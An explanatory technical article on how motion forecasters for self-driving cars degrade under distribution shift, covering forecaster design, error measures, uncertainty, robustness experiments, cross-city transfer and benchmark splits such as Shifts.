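# Detecting distribution shift in motion forecasting for autonomous driving

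## What a motion forecaster does and what distribution shift means

A motion forecaster predicts where vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds, based on their past movement and the road layout. Many papers call this task trajectory prediction. A self-driving vehicle uses the forecasts to plan its own path. Today the forecaster is usually a neural network trained on many recorded traffic scenes, and it works well in scenes that resemble them. Distribution shift means that the scenes on the road follow a different distribution from the training scenes. Forecasts then tend to get worse, often with no sign of it in the forecasts themselves. A shift detector computes a score that is meant to rise when the distribution shifts.

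### Between perception and planning

Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, describe forecasting as one module in a chain. Localisation works out where the vehicle is. Perception turns sensor data into a list of tracked objects, the forecaster extends their tracks into the future, and the planner picks a path for the vehicle, which the controls carry out. The planner needs forecasts because a car takes time to change its speed, and a sudden change is uncomfortable or even dangerous for the people inside, as Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shifts*. The car therefore has to start making room before a conflict exists.

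When an upstream component fails, for example when the tracker loses a pedestrian for half a second, the forecaster receives an unusual input. Benchmarks mostly don't show this problem because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they use clean tracks that no vehicle on the road has. A bad forecast does harm only if it changes what the planner does.

### From tracks and lanes to weighted paths

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2022) presented the Hierarchical Vector Transformer, a small, fast forecaster, in *HiVT*. It makes a good worked example because much of the work on shift detection builds on it. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) still attach their detector to it in *Forecasting the Past*, and *Active Client Selection in Federated Trajectory Prediction with Uncertainty-Awareness and Heterogeneous Complexity* (2026) uses it as the lightweight option beside a more recent forecaster, HPNet.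 The larger of its two versions has about 2.5 million parameters, while the four forecasters that Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested for robustness in *ControlledShifts* range from 1.5 to 27 million.

On the Argoverse driving dataset, HiVT receives two seconds of motion, sampled ten times a second, and forecasts the next three seconds. It represents the input as vectors. Each step of a track becomes the displacement since the previous step. *Supplementary Material for HiVT* (2022) describes how each lane's ten points become nine segments, with labels for whether the segment lies in an intersection, belongs to a turning lane or has traffic control. Other vectors give the positions of road users and lane segments relative to one another. The input contains no absolute coordinates, so moving the whole scene a kilometre east would not change it.

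The encoder then builds one vector per road user. For a car, for example, it takes everything within 50 metres and rotates it to match the car's heading. At each past time step it combines the car's motion with that of its neighbours by attention, a learned weighted average in which the weights depend on what the elements contain. A second attention stage runs along the time steps and condenses the two seconds into a single vector, and a third adds the nearby lanes. The resulting vector has 64 or 128 entries, depending on the version. The literature calls such entries latent features, and several detectors use no other input. In the small version, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the stage that runs along time raised the average error of the best path from 0.69 to 1.00 metres, while removing the lanes raised it to 0.77.

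A 50-metre circle leaves out the queue further up the road, so a global module next passes information between the vectors of all road users. Working locally first reduces computation, which would grow with the square of the total number of track steps and lane segments if each were compared with every other. With the global module, the larger version needs about 20 milliseconds per scene.

Last comes the decoder. It turns the vectors into several possible paths for each road user, each with a weight. The original HiVT returns six, with a Laplace distribution around every forecast position. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, replaced this with a Gaussian mixture of five paths, the form that most of the detectors in later sections assume. Write $x$ for everything observable in a scene, that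 is, the tracks so far and the map, and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the positions one road user will really take. The forecast is the density

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\!\left(y_t;\ \mu_k^t,\ (\sigma_k^t)^2 I\right).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of path $k$, and the weights sum to one. The point $\mu_k^t$ is where path $k$ puts the road user at step $t$, and $\sigma_k^t$ is the spread around that point in metres, equal in both directions because $I$ is the two-by-two identity matrix. Because the formula takes a product over steps, the deviations at successive steps are independent once a path is fixed. The model can therefore represent a turning car's tendency to keep turning only through the choice of path.

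### Measuring the error of a forecast

Two of the standard error measures are distances. The average displacement error (ADE) of a path is its mean distance from the true path, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \mu^t - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \mu^T - y_T \rVert.$$

A forecaster that returns several paths is usually scored on its best one, using minADE and minFDE, the smallest ADE and FDE over the paths. Zhou and colleagues instead choose the path with the best endpoint and report its ADE. Suppose a car drives straight at five metres per second and the forecaster returns two paths, one straight but slightly slow and one turning off. Positions are in metres.

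| Time | True position | Path A (weight 0.6) | Error of A | Path B (weight 0.4) | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 0 | (4, 0) | 1 |
| 2 s | (10, 0) | (9, 0) | 1 | (10, 3) | 3 |
| 3 s | (15, 0) | (13, 0) | 2 | (12, 4) | 5 |

Path A has an ADE of 1 metre and an FDE of 2 metres. For path B, they are 3 and 5 metres. The minADE is therefore 1 metre and the minFDE is 2 metres. Neither number depends on the weights, so a forecaster that gave path A a weight of 0.05 would get the same scores.

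The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, closes that gap. It is $-\ln q(y \mid x)$, minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to what really happened. With a spread of one metre everywhere, the squared errors of path A add up to 5, path B contributes next to nothing, and

$$\text{NLL} \approx 3\ln 2\pi - \ln 0.6 + \tfrac{5}{2} \approx 8.5.$$

If the weight of path A drops to 0.05, the NLL rises to 11.0. If the weight stays at 0.6 but the spread is halved to half a metre, the forecast becomes more confident about the same slightly wrong positions, and the NLL rises to 11.9. The NLL therefore penalises misplaced confidence, which displacement errors do not measure. Its absolute level means little. A density can exceed one, so the NLL can be negative, and Wiederer and colleagues report an average of about −20 on familiar scenes. Malinin and colleagues use a corrected version that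 fixes the spread at one metre and subtracts $T \ln 2\pi$, so that a perfect forecast scores zero. The original example would score 3.0.

### Two kinds of uncertainty at a junction

A car approaches a T-junction without indicating. It may go left or right, and neither its past motion nor the map shows which. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the situation itself. Even a forecaster trained on a million such approaches should return two paths with about half the weight each. Malinin and colleagues use this case to show how a badly chosen measure can reward the wrong forecast. If the measure is the ADE averaged over paths by weight, the forecast that scores best sends every path straight ahead, between the two real options and off the road. In their numerical version, the car ends up about ten metres to one side or the other, with equal chances. The corrected NLL, where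 lower is better, is about 1 for two separate paths and about 51 for the straight-ahead forecast.

When the car reaches a kind of junction that never appeared in training, such as one where trams cross and have priority, the forecaster still returns paths, weights and spreads, but they are extrapolations and may be badly wrong. This second kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, comes from missing knowledge, and recordings from such junctions would reduce it. It is hard to detect because the mixture has no separate parameter for it. Training fits $\pi_k$ and $\sigma_k^t$ to how uncertain the future was in the training scenes, but does not constrain them elsewhere. Two equal weights may therefore come from a familiar junction with two exits or from a scene unlike any in training, and a single confident path may be a sound forecast or an unfounded one.

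### What shifts when the distribution shifts

The probability of a scene $x$ followed by a future $y$ is $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. Here $p$ is the true distribution, and $q$ above is the forecaster's estimate of $p(y \mid x)$. Either $p(x)$ or $p(y \mid x)$ can differ between training and deployment.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (statisticians call them covariates), $p(x)$, changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this the natural assumption when the inputs cause the outputs, and a traffic situation does largely cause what happens next. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists the sources of such shift: faults in sensors or software, weather beyond what the designers planned for, training data that over-represents some situations,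 and use outside the intended area, as when someone imports a car designed for American roads into Britain. For a forecaster, this might mean roundabouts after training on grid streets, or tracks that flicker because a camera has slipped.

In conditional shift, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift, scenes look the same but lead to different futures than in training. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives an example from traffic-signal control, where the same number of waiting vehicles can change over the next few minutes in a way it never did in training. In motion forecasting, the usual case is a new city where drivers have different habits. For example, 70 per cent of drivers approaching a certain kind of junction in the training city might go straight and the rest turn, while in the new city only 40 per cent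 go straight after identical approaches.

No detector that reads only the past and the map can find this second kind of shift in its pure form. If $p(x)$ is the same in both cities, then any score computed from $x$ also has the same distribution in both, and no threshold on it does better than guessing. Detecting the shift requires the real futures, which the vehicle observes a few seconds later, and it requires many of them. One turning car does not show a shift, since 30 per cent turned before. The weight the forecaster gave to the chosen option contributes $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$ to the NLL when a car goes straight and $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$ when it turns, which averages 0.61 in the old city and 0.87 in the new one. That difference is too small to detect from a single crossing, but over a hundred crossings the vehicle would record about 60 turns instead of the expected 30, an excess of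 more than six standard deviations.

The two kinds of shift rarely occur separately. In a city where more drivers turn, more cars will be partway through a turn when observed, so a change in driving habits also changes the observed tracks somewhat. A new city also has different road layouts as well as different drivers. The division between the two kinds also depends on what the developer includes in $x$. The Argoverse data used to train HiVT do not include the state of the traffic lights, so longer red phases in a new city would appear partly as conditional shift, because the delay before cars move would differ even with the same queue and lanes. If the developer added the lights to the input, much of that change would move into $p(x)$, where a detector could find it.

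### Four questions that papers often merge

The question of whether a forecaster still works in a given setting can mean at least four things, and a detector built for one may be useless for another.

*Is the scene novel?* This can be answered immediately by comparing $x$ with the training data, which covers a narrower range of conditions than the vehicle is meant to handle. Hodge and colleagues give the example of traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions a European car is meant to handle, while a rare European sign is within them but may still be novel to the model.

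A scene's novelty is a poor guide to whether the forecast is wrong. On an empty, straight road in a country absent from the training data, a forecast that a car will carry on at the same speed is probably right. At a familiar junction, a forecast can fail because a driver changes their mind. Malinin and colleagues make the general point that a forecaster can be accurate on some shifted scenes and poor on rare scenes of the kind it trained on, so splitting data into familiar and shifted need not separate good forecasts from bad ones. Experiments by Wiederer and colleagues support this. They added two modules to their forecaster, one that measures how unusual the latent features are and one that estimates the size of the coming error. The first was better at picking out shifted scenes but much worse than the second at ranking forecasts by error.

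A single scene cannot show whether traffic has changed over time, as the hundred crossings above suggest. Detecting such a change requires a record of forecasts and outcomes, and a rule for deciding when errors have stayed high for too long. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) addresses this problem using only past forecast errors as input. It reports that errors on ordinary roads already alternate between calmer and noisier periods, so a fixed threshold is inadequate. This approach can detect conditional shift, but only after a delay.

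Not every forecast error endangers the vehicle. A forecast that misplaces a car by five metres is harmless if that car is behind and driving away, but a one-metre error about a pedestrian at the kerb may determine whether the vehicle brakes. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) measures how forecast errors affect the cost of the vehicle's own plan and raises an alarm only for failures that are harmful in that sense. Such a monitor can correctly raise no alarm in a thoroughly novel scene if the forecast errors there do not harm the plan.

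### Detectors added after training

Most of the detectors in the later sections are post-hoc, meaning the developer adds them to a trained forecaster without changing its weights or forecasts. Wiederer and colleagues train the encoder and decoder, freeze their weights, and then fit the two extra modules to the encoder's output vectors. De Vita and colleagues likewise freeze the encoder and train a separate decoder on top of it.

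A separate detector is practical for a company that already has a forecaster in service because it leaves the forecasts unchanged. The accuracy tests and safety evidence gathered for the forecaster still hold, and the forecaster does not need retraining. The extra computation can also be small. The two modules of Wiederer and colleagues add 0.14 milliseconds per scene, about 5 per cent, whereas running five forecasters and comparing their forecasts adds 400 per cent. Building the detector into the model lets one algorithm do both jobs, but Hodge and colleagues note that the detector's performance is then tightly coupled to the model's.

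A post-hoc detector that works on latent features also can't use information that the encoder discards. HiVT's local encoder discards whatever lies more than 50 metres from a road user. If there is a police roadblock 80 metres ahead of a car, the car's vector doesn't change until the car or one of its neighbours starts to slow down, so a detector that reads only this vector can't respond to the roadblock before then.

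## Why forecasts get worse in unfamiliar scenes

Training rewards a forecaster for using any pattern that predicts the future in the training scenes. Some of these patterns hold on any road, for example that a car can't slide sideways. Others may hold only in the recordings, where most cars keep their speed and direction, parked cars line the edge of the road and tracks are smooth. A forecaster that relies on these narrower patterns scores well until it is used in scenes without them. Several experiments change one such pattern at a time.

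### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, took scenes from Argoverse and bent the road ahead of the car. They rotated each scene so that the car faced along the $x$ axis, then shifted every map point sideways by an amount that depended on how far ahead it lay:

$$(s_x,\ s_y) \;\mapsto\; \bigl(s_x,\ s_y + f(s_x - b)\bigr), \qquad b = 5 \text{ metres}.$$

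The function $f$ is zero for negative values, so the road up to five metres ahead stays as it was. They used single turns, double turns and ripples. In one of their single turns, $f(u) = 0.002u^3$ for the first ten metres, after which the road continues straight at the angle it has reached. The lane has shifted 2 metres to the side ten metres after the bend starts, and 8 metres to the side after twenty. If a forecast has the vehicle continuing straight at nine metres per second, it places the vehicle 8 metres to the side of the lane at the twenty-metre point. The vehicle would get there after 2.8 seconds, which is within Argoverse's three-second horizon.

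A bend is a fair test only if a car could drive it, so Bahari and colleagues capped the speed at $\sqrt{\mu g R}$, where $R$ is the tightest radius of the new road, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $\mu = 0.7$ is the friction coefficient. They slowed the observed track where it exceeded this cap. For each scene and forecaster, they then searched for the bend that put the largest share of the forecast off the road.

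On the original scenes, at most 2 per cent of forecasts from the three learned models, all from 2020, left the road at any point, mostly because of errors in the map. On the bent roads, the figure was 66 per cent for LaneGCN, 63 per cent for WIMP and 82 per cent for DATF. A rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane stayed on the road throughout.

Those are worst-case rates, because the search selected bends that caused failures. With the gentlest bends, LaneGCN's forecasts left the road in 8 per cent of scenes. Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for real places that resembled their bent roads, and LaneGCN's forecasts left the road in some of those too.

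They speculate that the past track already reveals the future in most training scenes, so training does little to teach the forecaster to use the map. But the past track does not show a bend that begins ahead of the car. Further training supports this explanation by showing that the network could use the map better than its first training had required. After ten more passes over a mixture of original and bent scenes, LaneGCN's off-road rate fell from 66 to 46 per cent, while its errors on the original scenes stayed the same.

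### Deleting irrelevant road users

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether forecasters depend on road users that have no influence on the vehicle. Five people watched each recording in the validation part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every road user that might affect how a human would drive the recording car. A road user counted as relevant if at least one of the five marked it, and only 13 per cent met this standard. The researchers then deleted all the others and had each forecaster predict the recording car's path. A human would have driven the same way without them, so the forecast should not have changed.

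The average error hardly changed. For the forecaster MultiPath++, minADE rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because improvements in about 43 per cent of scenes offset many of the losses elsewhere. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute change per scene, which was 0.141 metres for MultiPath++, or 37.5 per cent of its original error. Across six versions of three forecasters, this average ranged from 25 to 38 per cent of the original error. The error changed little in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some by as much as eight.

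In one bad case, deleting the irrelevant road users made MultiPath++ forecast right turns in the middle of a straight road. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that forecasters partly infer the drivable area from the positions of other vehicles, even though the map is in the input. If so, forecasters are underusing the map here, as they did on the bent roads.

Deleting irrelevant road users also leaves streets unusually empty, which explains part of the result. When the researchers removed only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Removing the relevant ones produced an average change of 0.145 metres, so the forecasters could distinguish the two groups to some extent. Randomly removing stationary road users during training reduced the change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres for a version of MultiPath++ trained to forecast all road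 users, and it also reduced the error on unaltered scenes.

More recent tests show the same weakness. Navarro and colleagues hid irrelevant road users in the most crowded scenes and found that the minFDE of four forecasters was 21 to 27 per cent higher than on ordinary scenes, though crowded scenes may be harder to forecast anyway.

### Nudging the observed track

A forecaster receives the tracker's estimates of other cars' positions, not their exact positions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how much small changes to these positions can increase forecast error. They imagined an attacker driving near the self-driving car, and used the forecaster's gradients to find the attacker's path that maximised the error. No point could move more than a metre from the original track. Speed, acceleration and the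 rate of change of acceleration had to stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the data, so that a real car could drive the path.

Across ten combinations of forecaster and dataset, the attacks raised the average displacement error (ADE) by 167 per cent on average. In 62 per cent of attacks, the forecast moved by more than half a lane (1.85 metres). On the Apolloscape dataset, attacks limited to 20 centimetres still raised the ADE by 86 per cent, and 27 per cent of the deviations exceeded half a lane.

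Such small changes matter because a forecaster extrapolates. Apolloscape records two positions per second. If one position is 20 centimetres too far back and the next 20 centimetres too far forward, the apparent speed is 0.8 metres per second too high, which adds up to an error of 2.4 metres over a three-second forecast. The attacked tracks also kept switching between speeding up and slowing down, a pattern that is rare in normal driving and therefore in the training data.

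Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the forecaster a map, since the attacker can't alter it. On the nuScenes dataset, a map lowered the average error of the forecaster Trajectron++ from 5.3 to 2.7 metres without an attack, and from 8.7 to 6.8 metres under attack. The attack therefore added 3.4 metres of error without the map and 4.1 metres with it, so the map made the forecasts more accurate but didn't reduce the error added by the attack.

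Ordinary tracking noise is not chosen to maximise error, so these numbers are an upper range for what a vehicle would meet by accident. Still, about 90 per cent of the attacks computed against one forecaster also raised the error of another, which suggests the designs share a weakness. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) put stricter limits on the attacker by generating the altered tracks with a model of vehicle dynamics, and still raised forecast errors by more than 50 per cent.

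Defences against adversarial attacks can make forecasts less accurate on normal data. When Zhang and colleagues smoothed every track before forecasting, errors under attack fell by 13 per cent, but errors on normal tracks rose by 28 per cent, because smoothed tracks no longer resembled the training data. Training on attacked tracks works better. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, used it to improve accuracy under attack by 46 per cent, with a 3 per cent loss of accuracy on clean data.

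### Moving to another dataset or city

Driving datasets differ in format as well as in traffic. Argoverse 2 supplies five seconds of past motion and Waymo only one. Map points are about half a metre apart in Waymo and a metre apart in nuScenes, and nuScenes omits vehicle sizes. An early comparison, *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction* (Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues, 2022), ran two forecasters across four datasets. But when a forecaster loses accuracy between raw datasets, the drop could come from the file format as much as from the traffic.

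*UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) removed most of the format differences. It gave every forecaster two seconds of history at ten samples per second, resampled the maps to half a metre and placed each forecast vehicle at the origin of its own coordinate frame. The table gives the results for MTR, a forecaster with 60 million parameters, measured by Brier-minFDE. This measure adds $(1-p)^2$ to the minFDE, where $p$ is the weight of the best path. The added term is at most one, so the large differences come almost entirely from distance.

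| Training data | Training tracks | Error on nuScenes | Error on Argoverse 2 | Error on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

On each dataset, the forecaster trained on that dataset outperformed those trained on any other single dataset. When tested on Waymo, the forecaster trained on nuScenes had more than three times the error of the one trained on Waymo.

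Differences in sensors and labelling could still explain part of this, so Feng and colleagues also compared cities within one dataset, nuPlan. They trained a separate version of AutoBot, a small forecaster, on 10,000 samples from each city. In Pittsburgh, the version trained there had an error of 2.4, compared with 4.1 for the Boston version and 4.9 for the Singapore version. Singapore's result is unsurprising because traffic there drives on the left, but the Boston version also did much worse than the local one, even though traffic drives on the right in both cities.

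Newer studies still find this gap. In *STraj*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained LaneGCN and the more recent HPNet on data from Pittsburgh and tested them on data from Miami, where minADE was 44 to 61 per cent worse and minFDE 53 to 69 per cent worse. The two cities differ in how many road users and lane segments a typical scene contains. *Beyond Features* (2025) reports transfers of the forecaster QCNet between the urban Argoverse 2 dataset and a broader one with rural roads and speeds up to 150 kilometres per hour. QCNet lost more accuracy when transferred from the urban dataset to the broader one than in the other direction.

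Distribution shift can occur even at a single location. *INT2* (2023) compares rush-hour and off-peak traffic at the same junctions, so only the traffic differs, not the map.

One remedy is to use coordinates in which different roads look more alike. *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenet-Based Domain Normalization* (2023) divides Argoverse into ten kinds of road, trains on seven and finds that existing forecasters get worse on the other three. It addresses this with Frenet coordinates, which give a position as a distance along a reference line, such as a lane, and a distance to the side of it. In these coordinates, a car that follows its lane around one of Bahari and colleagues' bends moves almost straight ahead. However, the method needs a suitable reference line, and at a junction a car may follow any of several lanes.

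### Rare manoeuvres and unusual vehicles

In the three datasets that Feng and colleagues combined, 54 to 68 per cent of tracks go straight and U-turns are rare. An MTR model trained and tested on nuScenes made larger errors on the rarer manoeuvres. Its Brier-minFDE was 2.58 on straight tracks, 4.85 on left turns and 8.13 on U-turns to the right, though the last figure must rest on few examples. The average error would therefore be higher in a city with more turning traffic, even if each manoeuvre looked the same as in training.

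Training on other examples of the manoeuvre improves forecasts. MTR trained on all three datasets scored 2.31 on straight tracks, 2.82 on left turns and 2.98 on the same U-turns.

The improvement nearly disappears in the hardest scenes. Feng and colleagues ranked scenes by how far a Kalman filter, a simple method that extends the current motion, missed the true endpoint. The combined training data cut MTR's error from 4.52 to 2.97 in scenes where the filter missed by 30 to 50 metres, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 where it missed by 50 to 100 metres. In such a scene, a driver might brake hard from high speed for a reason that isn't apparent from the past tracks.

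Unusual vehicles are also harder to forecast when the input leaves out what makes them unusual. To make the datasets compatible, Feng and colleagues dropped vehicle size and kept position, velocity, heading, acceleration and a coarse type. An articulated bus and a small hatchback then have the same type, so the forecaster can tell them apart only by how they move. The bus may move much like a car until it swings wide at a corner. More recordings of buses would help little unless the developer also added size to the input.

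### Pedestrians

A car's lane rules out most of the paths it could take, while a person crossing a square can turn in any direction within a step. A model that forecasts pedestrian motion therefore relies more on the person's recent track, on the people nearby and on what it has learned about the site, such as where the doors are or which corner people cut. What it learned about the doors at one site doesn't help at another, and may make the forecast worse if the model bends paths towards a door that isn't there.

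Crowds also change how people react to one another. Two people walking towards each other on a quiet pavement may step aside early and leave a wide gap, but in a packed street they pass shoulder to shoulder. A forecaster trained on quiet pavements would predict swerves in the crowd that never happen. A detection system could detect this change before anyone has passed only if its input covers the whole crowd, not just the two people.

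Published scores on ETH/UCY, the standard test for pedestrian forecasters, usually describe performance at a site the forecaster has not seen. ETH/UCY consists of five sets of recordings from fixed cameras, named eth, hotel, univ, zara1 and zara2. Researchers usually train on four sets and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each has been the test set once.

Leave-one-out results on the five ETH/UCY scenes don't show how much accuracy a forecaster loses at a new site, because the protocol includes no forecaster trained at the test site. A high error at one site may mean that people there behave differently from those in the training data, or just that they are harder to predict. The sites are also not fully independent, since zara1 and zara2 show the same street and a forecaster tested on one is trained on the other. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene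 Embeddings* (2026) instead treats each of the five as a separate dataset, alongside 19 other pedestrian and vehicle datasets, and tests whether the distance between two datasets in a learned embedding predicts how well forecasters transfer between them.

Data recorded from cars are biased in a different way, because they contain long stretches of people walking along the road and comparatively few steps off the kerb, where a forecast matters most. Roelofs and colleagues found that pedestrians were less likely than vehicles or cyclists to matter to the driver, and suggest this is because many stay on the pavement. A person who steps out from behind a van also has a very short track. *Adapting to Length Shift* (2024) treats a change in track length as a distribution shift. It compares a forecaster trained on eight past time steps and tested on other lengths with versions trained separately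 for each length.

*Uncertainty-aware pseudo labels for domain adaptation in pedestrian trajectory prediction* (Poibrenski, Nozarian and colleagues, 2023) addresses the rise in error at new sites by training a second forecaster on the paths a first one predicts there. The method needs a way to keep bad predictions out of the second forecaster's training, but a forecaster's own uncertainty estimates are least reliable at new sites.

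### Why the forecast gives no warning

LaneGCN returns several paths, each weighted by its estimated likelihood. Bahari and colleagues scored only the path with the highest weight, which left the road in two thirds of the bent scenes. This happens because of how training sets the spread and the weights.

Training minimises the average NLL over the training scenes. Take a group of similar scenes in which the forecaster returns one path with spread $\sigma$, and let $e$ be its distance from the true position at some time step. The average contribution of that step to the NLL is

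$$\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is smallest when $\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}[e^2]/2$. Training therefore pushes the spread towards the size of the errors the forecaster makes on scenes of that kind. If the root-mean-square error there is 1.4 metres, the best spread is one metre.

If the road instead bends ahead, the past track still looks like an ordinary straight approach. A forecaster that makes little use of the map may again predict a spread of about one metre, and then miss by eight metres. This step adds 33.8 to the NLL. A spread of 5.7 metres would have reduced that to 6.3, but the network was not trained to widen the spread in such a scene. The spread does sometimes grow, for instance when a new junction resembles familiar ones where drivers were hard to predict, but training doesn't guarantee it.

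The mixture also can't assign weight to "none of these", because its weights must sum to one. When every predicted path is wrong, the least implausible one may still get a weight of 0.9.

*Stochasticity in Motion* makes the missing quantity precise. *Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) measures epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between the future $y$ and the network's parameters $w$, given the scene and the training data:

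$$\underbrace{H\bigl[\mathbb{E}_{w}\, q(y \mid x, w)\bigr]}_{\text{total}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\, H\bigl[q(y \mid x, w)\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and the averages are taken over the parameter settings that remain plausible after training. The difference is large when plausible networks make confident forecasts that contradict each other. With only one network, the two terms are equal, so the difference is zero even in unfamiliar scenes.

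### More data and larger models

If forecasts fail where training data are missing, the obvious remedy is to collect more data. Feng and colleagues argue for larger and more diverse datasets, and their results support this. Training on all three datasets cut MTR's error on nuScenes from 2.86 to 2.27, which put it first on the public nuScenes leaderboard at the time. The error of AutoBot, a much smaller model with 1.5 million parameters, fell only from 3.36 to 3.07, which suggests that a model needs enough capacity to benefit from the extra data.

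Training on more data also made the forecaster less dependent on irrelevant road users. Roelofs and colleagues trained MultiPath++ on growing shares of the Waymo data. Deleting irrelevant road users changed the error by 0.448 metres per scene when the model was trained on a tenth of the data, and by 0.226 metres when it was trained on all of it. Relative to the original error, the change fell from 37 to 25 per cent. Half of the data was enough to achieve most of the reduction.

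But Feng and colleagues trained the combined forecaster in *UniTraj* on data from every dataset they tested it on. Its good scores show that adding scenes from a place improves forecasts there, but not how well it would do somewhere new. The forecaster trained on Waymo alone gives better evidence of that. It had ten times as many training tracks as the one trained on Argoverse 2, yet its error on Argoverse 2 was 75 per cent higher. On nuScenes, its error came within 9 per cent of that of the forecaster trained on nuScenes, which had only 32,000 tracks to learn from.

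The variety of the training data matters, not just the amount. Feng and colleagues limited every training set to about 30,000 samples and measured AutoBot's average error across nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo. The error was 4.91 after training on nuScenes, 4.21 after Argoverse 2, 3.89 after Waymo and 3.06 after a mixture of the three. Turns make up about twice as large a share of Waymo as of the other two datasets, and Waymo has fewer easy scenes.

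The evidence that larger models cope better with unfamiliar scenes is weaker. In *UniTraj*, the small model AutoBot was the least accurate of three forecasters when tested on the dataset it was trained on, but the most accurate in four of the six transfers to a different dataset. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (2025), the smallest forecaster also transferred best between Argoverse 2 and Waymo, and it had the most built-in constraints on the paths it could produce. All the forecasters in that study performed poorly on Argoverse 2 even after training on the larger Waymo dataset. But AutoBot lost the most accuracy of the four forecasters in Navarro and colleagues' tests, so a low parameter count alone does not make a forecaster transfer well. Built-in constraints are a more plausible explanation, since a rule such as "follow the lane" holds on roads that no dataset contains.

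## Datasets and splits used to test for shift

Testing a shift detector requires scenes that resemble the forecaster's training data and scenes that don't. Researchers get the second kind by recording in new places and weather, withholding part of an existing dataset from training, or altering recorded tracks. The label "shifted" then means only that the scenes differ in the way the researchers chose. Forecasts may be no worse in those scenes, and checking the car's speed may be enough to identify them.

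### New cities and new weather

Malinin and colleagues built the vehicle part of their Shifts dataset from recordings by the self-driving cars of Yandex, a Russian technology company. It contains 600,000 scenes from six places and three seasons, in dry weather, rain, sleet and snow. Each ten-second scene has five samples per second. The forecaster receives the first five seconds and a map with traffic light states, and predicts where the vehicles go in the next five.

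In the standard split, the forecaster trains on 388,406 scenes from Moscow in dry weather. The evaluation set contains another 26,865 dry Moscow scenes and 9,939 shifted scenes, which come from Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv in any weather. Later papers, including the one by De Vita and colleagues, test detectors on these 36,804 scenes, 27 per cent of which are shifted. There is also a separate development set for tuning, whose shifted scenes come from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin.

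Malinin and colleagues measured how much forecasts from two model designs worsen under distribution shift, running each design alone and as an ensemble of five. One is a recurrent network that imitates recorded drivers. The other is a deep imitative model, which builds a probability density over paths one step at a time. Forecast errors are distances in metres.

| Forecaster | minADE, Moscow | minADE, shifted | minFDE, Moscow | minFDE, shifted | Corrected NLL, Moscow | Corrected NLL, shifted |
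|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, single | 0.829 | 1.084 | 1.733 | 2.420 | 60.2 | 98.8 |
| Recurrent, five | 0.777 | 1.014 | 1.636 | 2.278 | 57.8 | 95.0 |
| Imitative, single | 0.759 | 0.942 | 1.511 | 1.983 | 50.5 | 76.0 |
| Imitative, five | 0.728 | 0.918 | 1.493 | 2.000 | 51.2 | 78.9 |

Errors are higher in the final test cities than in Moscow, by 24 to 31 per cent for minADE and 31 to 40 per cent for minFDE. Using five networks lowers most of the errors but doesn't narrow the gap between Moscow and the other cities. In the development cities, minADE rises by only 9 to 17 per cent, so a developer who sets a detector's threshold on data from those cities is tuning it to a milder shift than the one in the final test.

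Weather plays a small part in this test. The evaluation recordings include 5,726 scenes with rain, sleet or snow, but 3,669 of them come from Moscow, and the standard split leaves those out. At most 2,057 of the 9,939 shifted scenes, about a fifth, can therefore be wet. Every wet scene in the test also comes from a new city, so a detector could score well by recognising unfamiliar road layouts alone. Researchers could isolate the effect of weather by comparing the unused wet Moscow scenes with dry scenes from the same city, and Malinin and colleagues supply tools for making such splits. Even then, weather would affect the forecaster's input only by changing how people drive, because precipitation is recorded as a scene tag and not in the tracks or the map.

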